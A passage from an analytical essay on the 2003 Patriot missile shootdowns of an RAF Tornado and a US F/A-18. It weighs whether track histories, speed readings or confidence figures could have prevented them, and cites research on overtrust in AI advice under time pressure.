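The console could probably already show a track's path, but only after three actions by the operator. Drawing the path automatically beside any new missile symbol would have saved time, which could have mattered in a one-minute decision. But a crew with no training in false alarms might have seen the path without recognising what was wrong with it.

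A confidence figure could easily have made things worse. Suppose it gave the probability that a track was within the limits for an anti-radiation missile, and the lower speed limit was 250 metres per second. A jet measured at 260, with a typical error of 5, would have about a 98 percent probability of being above the limit. If engineers lowered the limit to 200 to include a slower missile, the probability would be practically 100 percent. The broad criteria that the RAF Board blamed for the mistake would therefore have made the label look more certain.

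A better confidence figure would have accounted for the Tornado's failure to reply to IFF, but only if its designers knew how often friendly IFF failed. Since a missile never replies, a missing reply multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 50 if one friendly aircraft in 50 fails to reply, but by only five if one in five does. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly in 2003, so a figure based on its intended reliability would have greatly overstated the likelihood of a missile.

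Even a good confidence figure would have had limited effect, because the self-defence rule would still have allowed the crew to fire when the console showed 30 percent. A rule could have tied that permission to the figure, for example by making the crew look again after 20 seconds if confidence was below some threshold and the range allowed. Showing the flight path would have had a better chance of saving the Tornado than showing confidence, because it could have revealed that the criteria were wrong.

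### Speed and origin for the F/A-18

How much the unread speed data would have helped on 2 April depends on what the radar was following.

Suppose the label alone made a missile 18 percent likely, and that a slow speed reading appears for 1 percent of real ballistic missiles but 90 percent of false labels. These rates are invented. A slow reading would then cut the probability of a missile to about 0.2 percent, which should stop almost any crew from firing. This example applies if the computer mislabelled White's jet and the page showed the jet's real speed.

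If interference had produced a ghost target, the page might have shown a missile's speed. Suppose 90 percent of false labels and 99 percent of real missiles come with a fast reading. A fast reading then raises the probability that the missile is real only from 18 to 19 percent. A crew would probably take the reading as confirmation, though it is very weak evidence.

The point where the radar first detected the object might have been more revealing, because it was observed, while the launch point on the map was calculated. A track that began high in the air and far from the supposed launch point would look odd for a missile. But a radar can also first detect a real missile in mid-flight, so an operator would have needed to know where detection normally began.

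The battalion's Information and Coordination Central (ICC) also showed an "unknown" beside the missile track. If the unknown was White's jet and the missile was its ghost track, the two would have moved in step along the same line from the radar. A display of both tracks' past positions could have revealed the connection. This is speculative, since the unknown could have been the other F/A-18 or something else.

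A confidence figure could have misled the soldiers near Karbala. If the system treated the two batteries' labels as independent, each would multiply the odds of a missile by 990, and the screen would show about 99.5 percent. If both batteries had made the same mistake for the same reason, the correct probability would still be near 18 percent. The soldiers already found the batteries' agreement persuasive, and a figure of 99.5 percent would have given them a mathematical reason to believe it.

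The tactical director in the ICC, as well as the crew at Echo, also had to see the information before the launchers came to ready. Once the order to bring launchers to ready reached a battery in automatic mode, the computer fired without waiting for anyone to check the data. Alpha Battery had time to study the flight data and hold its fire, but Echo's crew expected a missile to hit its own position within seconds and was under orders to put defence against ballistic missiles first.

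Echo's crew had been warned of chemical attacks in the place it was defending, and expecting an attack would also have made it less likely to doubt a missile label. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was an enemy. When a briefing warned of a threat, they mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often, without becoming significantly better at recognising real enemies.

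A prominent speed reading at the ICC could have prevented the launch at the F/A-18 if the missile label belonged to the jet. If the label belonged to a ghost track, neither confidence nor track history would have been a reliable remedy. Blocking automatic fire on doubtful tracks would have helped in more cases than a display, because it would not have depended on someone reading the screen in time. It would still have failed if the computer had given a wrong label high confidence.

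### The price of doubt

More sophisticated software would not necessarily remove that last problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier work showing that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, so their confident predictions are often wrong. People may also follow bad advice even when lives seem to be at stake. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, random advice from a robot cut people's accuracy by about 20 percent in two simulations. Those participants had first identified each target themselves, whereas a Patriot crew usually began with the computer's label.

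Reading a confidence level takes time, and a low one seems to slow people further. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that when an AI displayed low confidence, clinicians agreed with it less and took longer over a diagnosis. The extra time is usually worth taking in a clinic. Near Karbala, where the crew had less than a minute's warning of a missile, the delay could have left them no time to fire.

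Showing operators confidence or track history may also help less under time pressure. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a measure of how much participants relied on an AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had to hurry. The increase is modest, but it suggests that people rely more on a computer's advice when they have less time to check it.

Crews might also learn to reject every doubtful label. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that many of McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did this, so they rejected good advice whenever the system was unsure but right. A Patriot crew that rejected a correct missile label would let the missile through.

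Suppose a display led crews to hold fire on one real missile in ten and on half of the friendly aircraft they would otherwise have shot down. In 2003, that display would have let about one missile through and saved one of the two aircraft. In an attack of 900 missiles, it would have let about 90 through. The threshold for holding fire would therefore have to change with the size of the expected attack. Headquarters would have to send each new setting to the batteries, but the one that shot down the Tornado had no data link to receive it.
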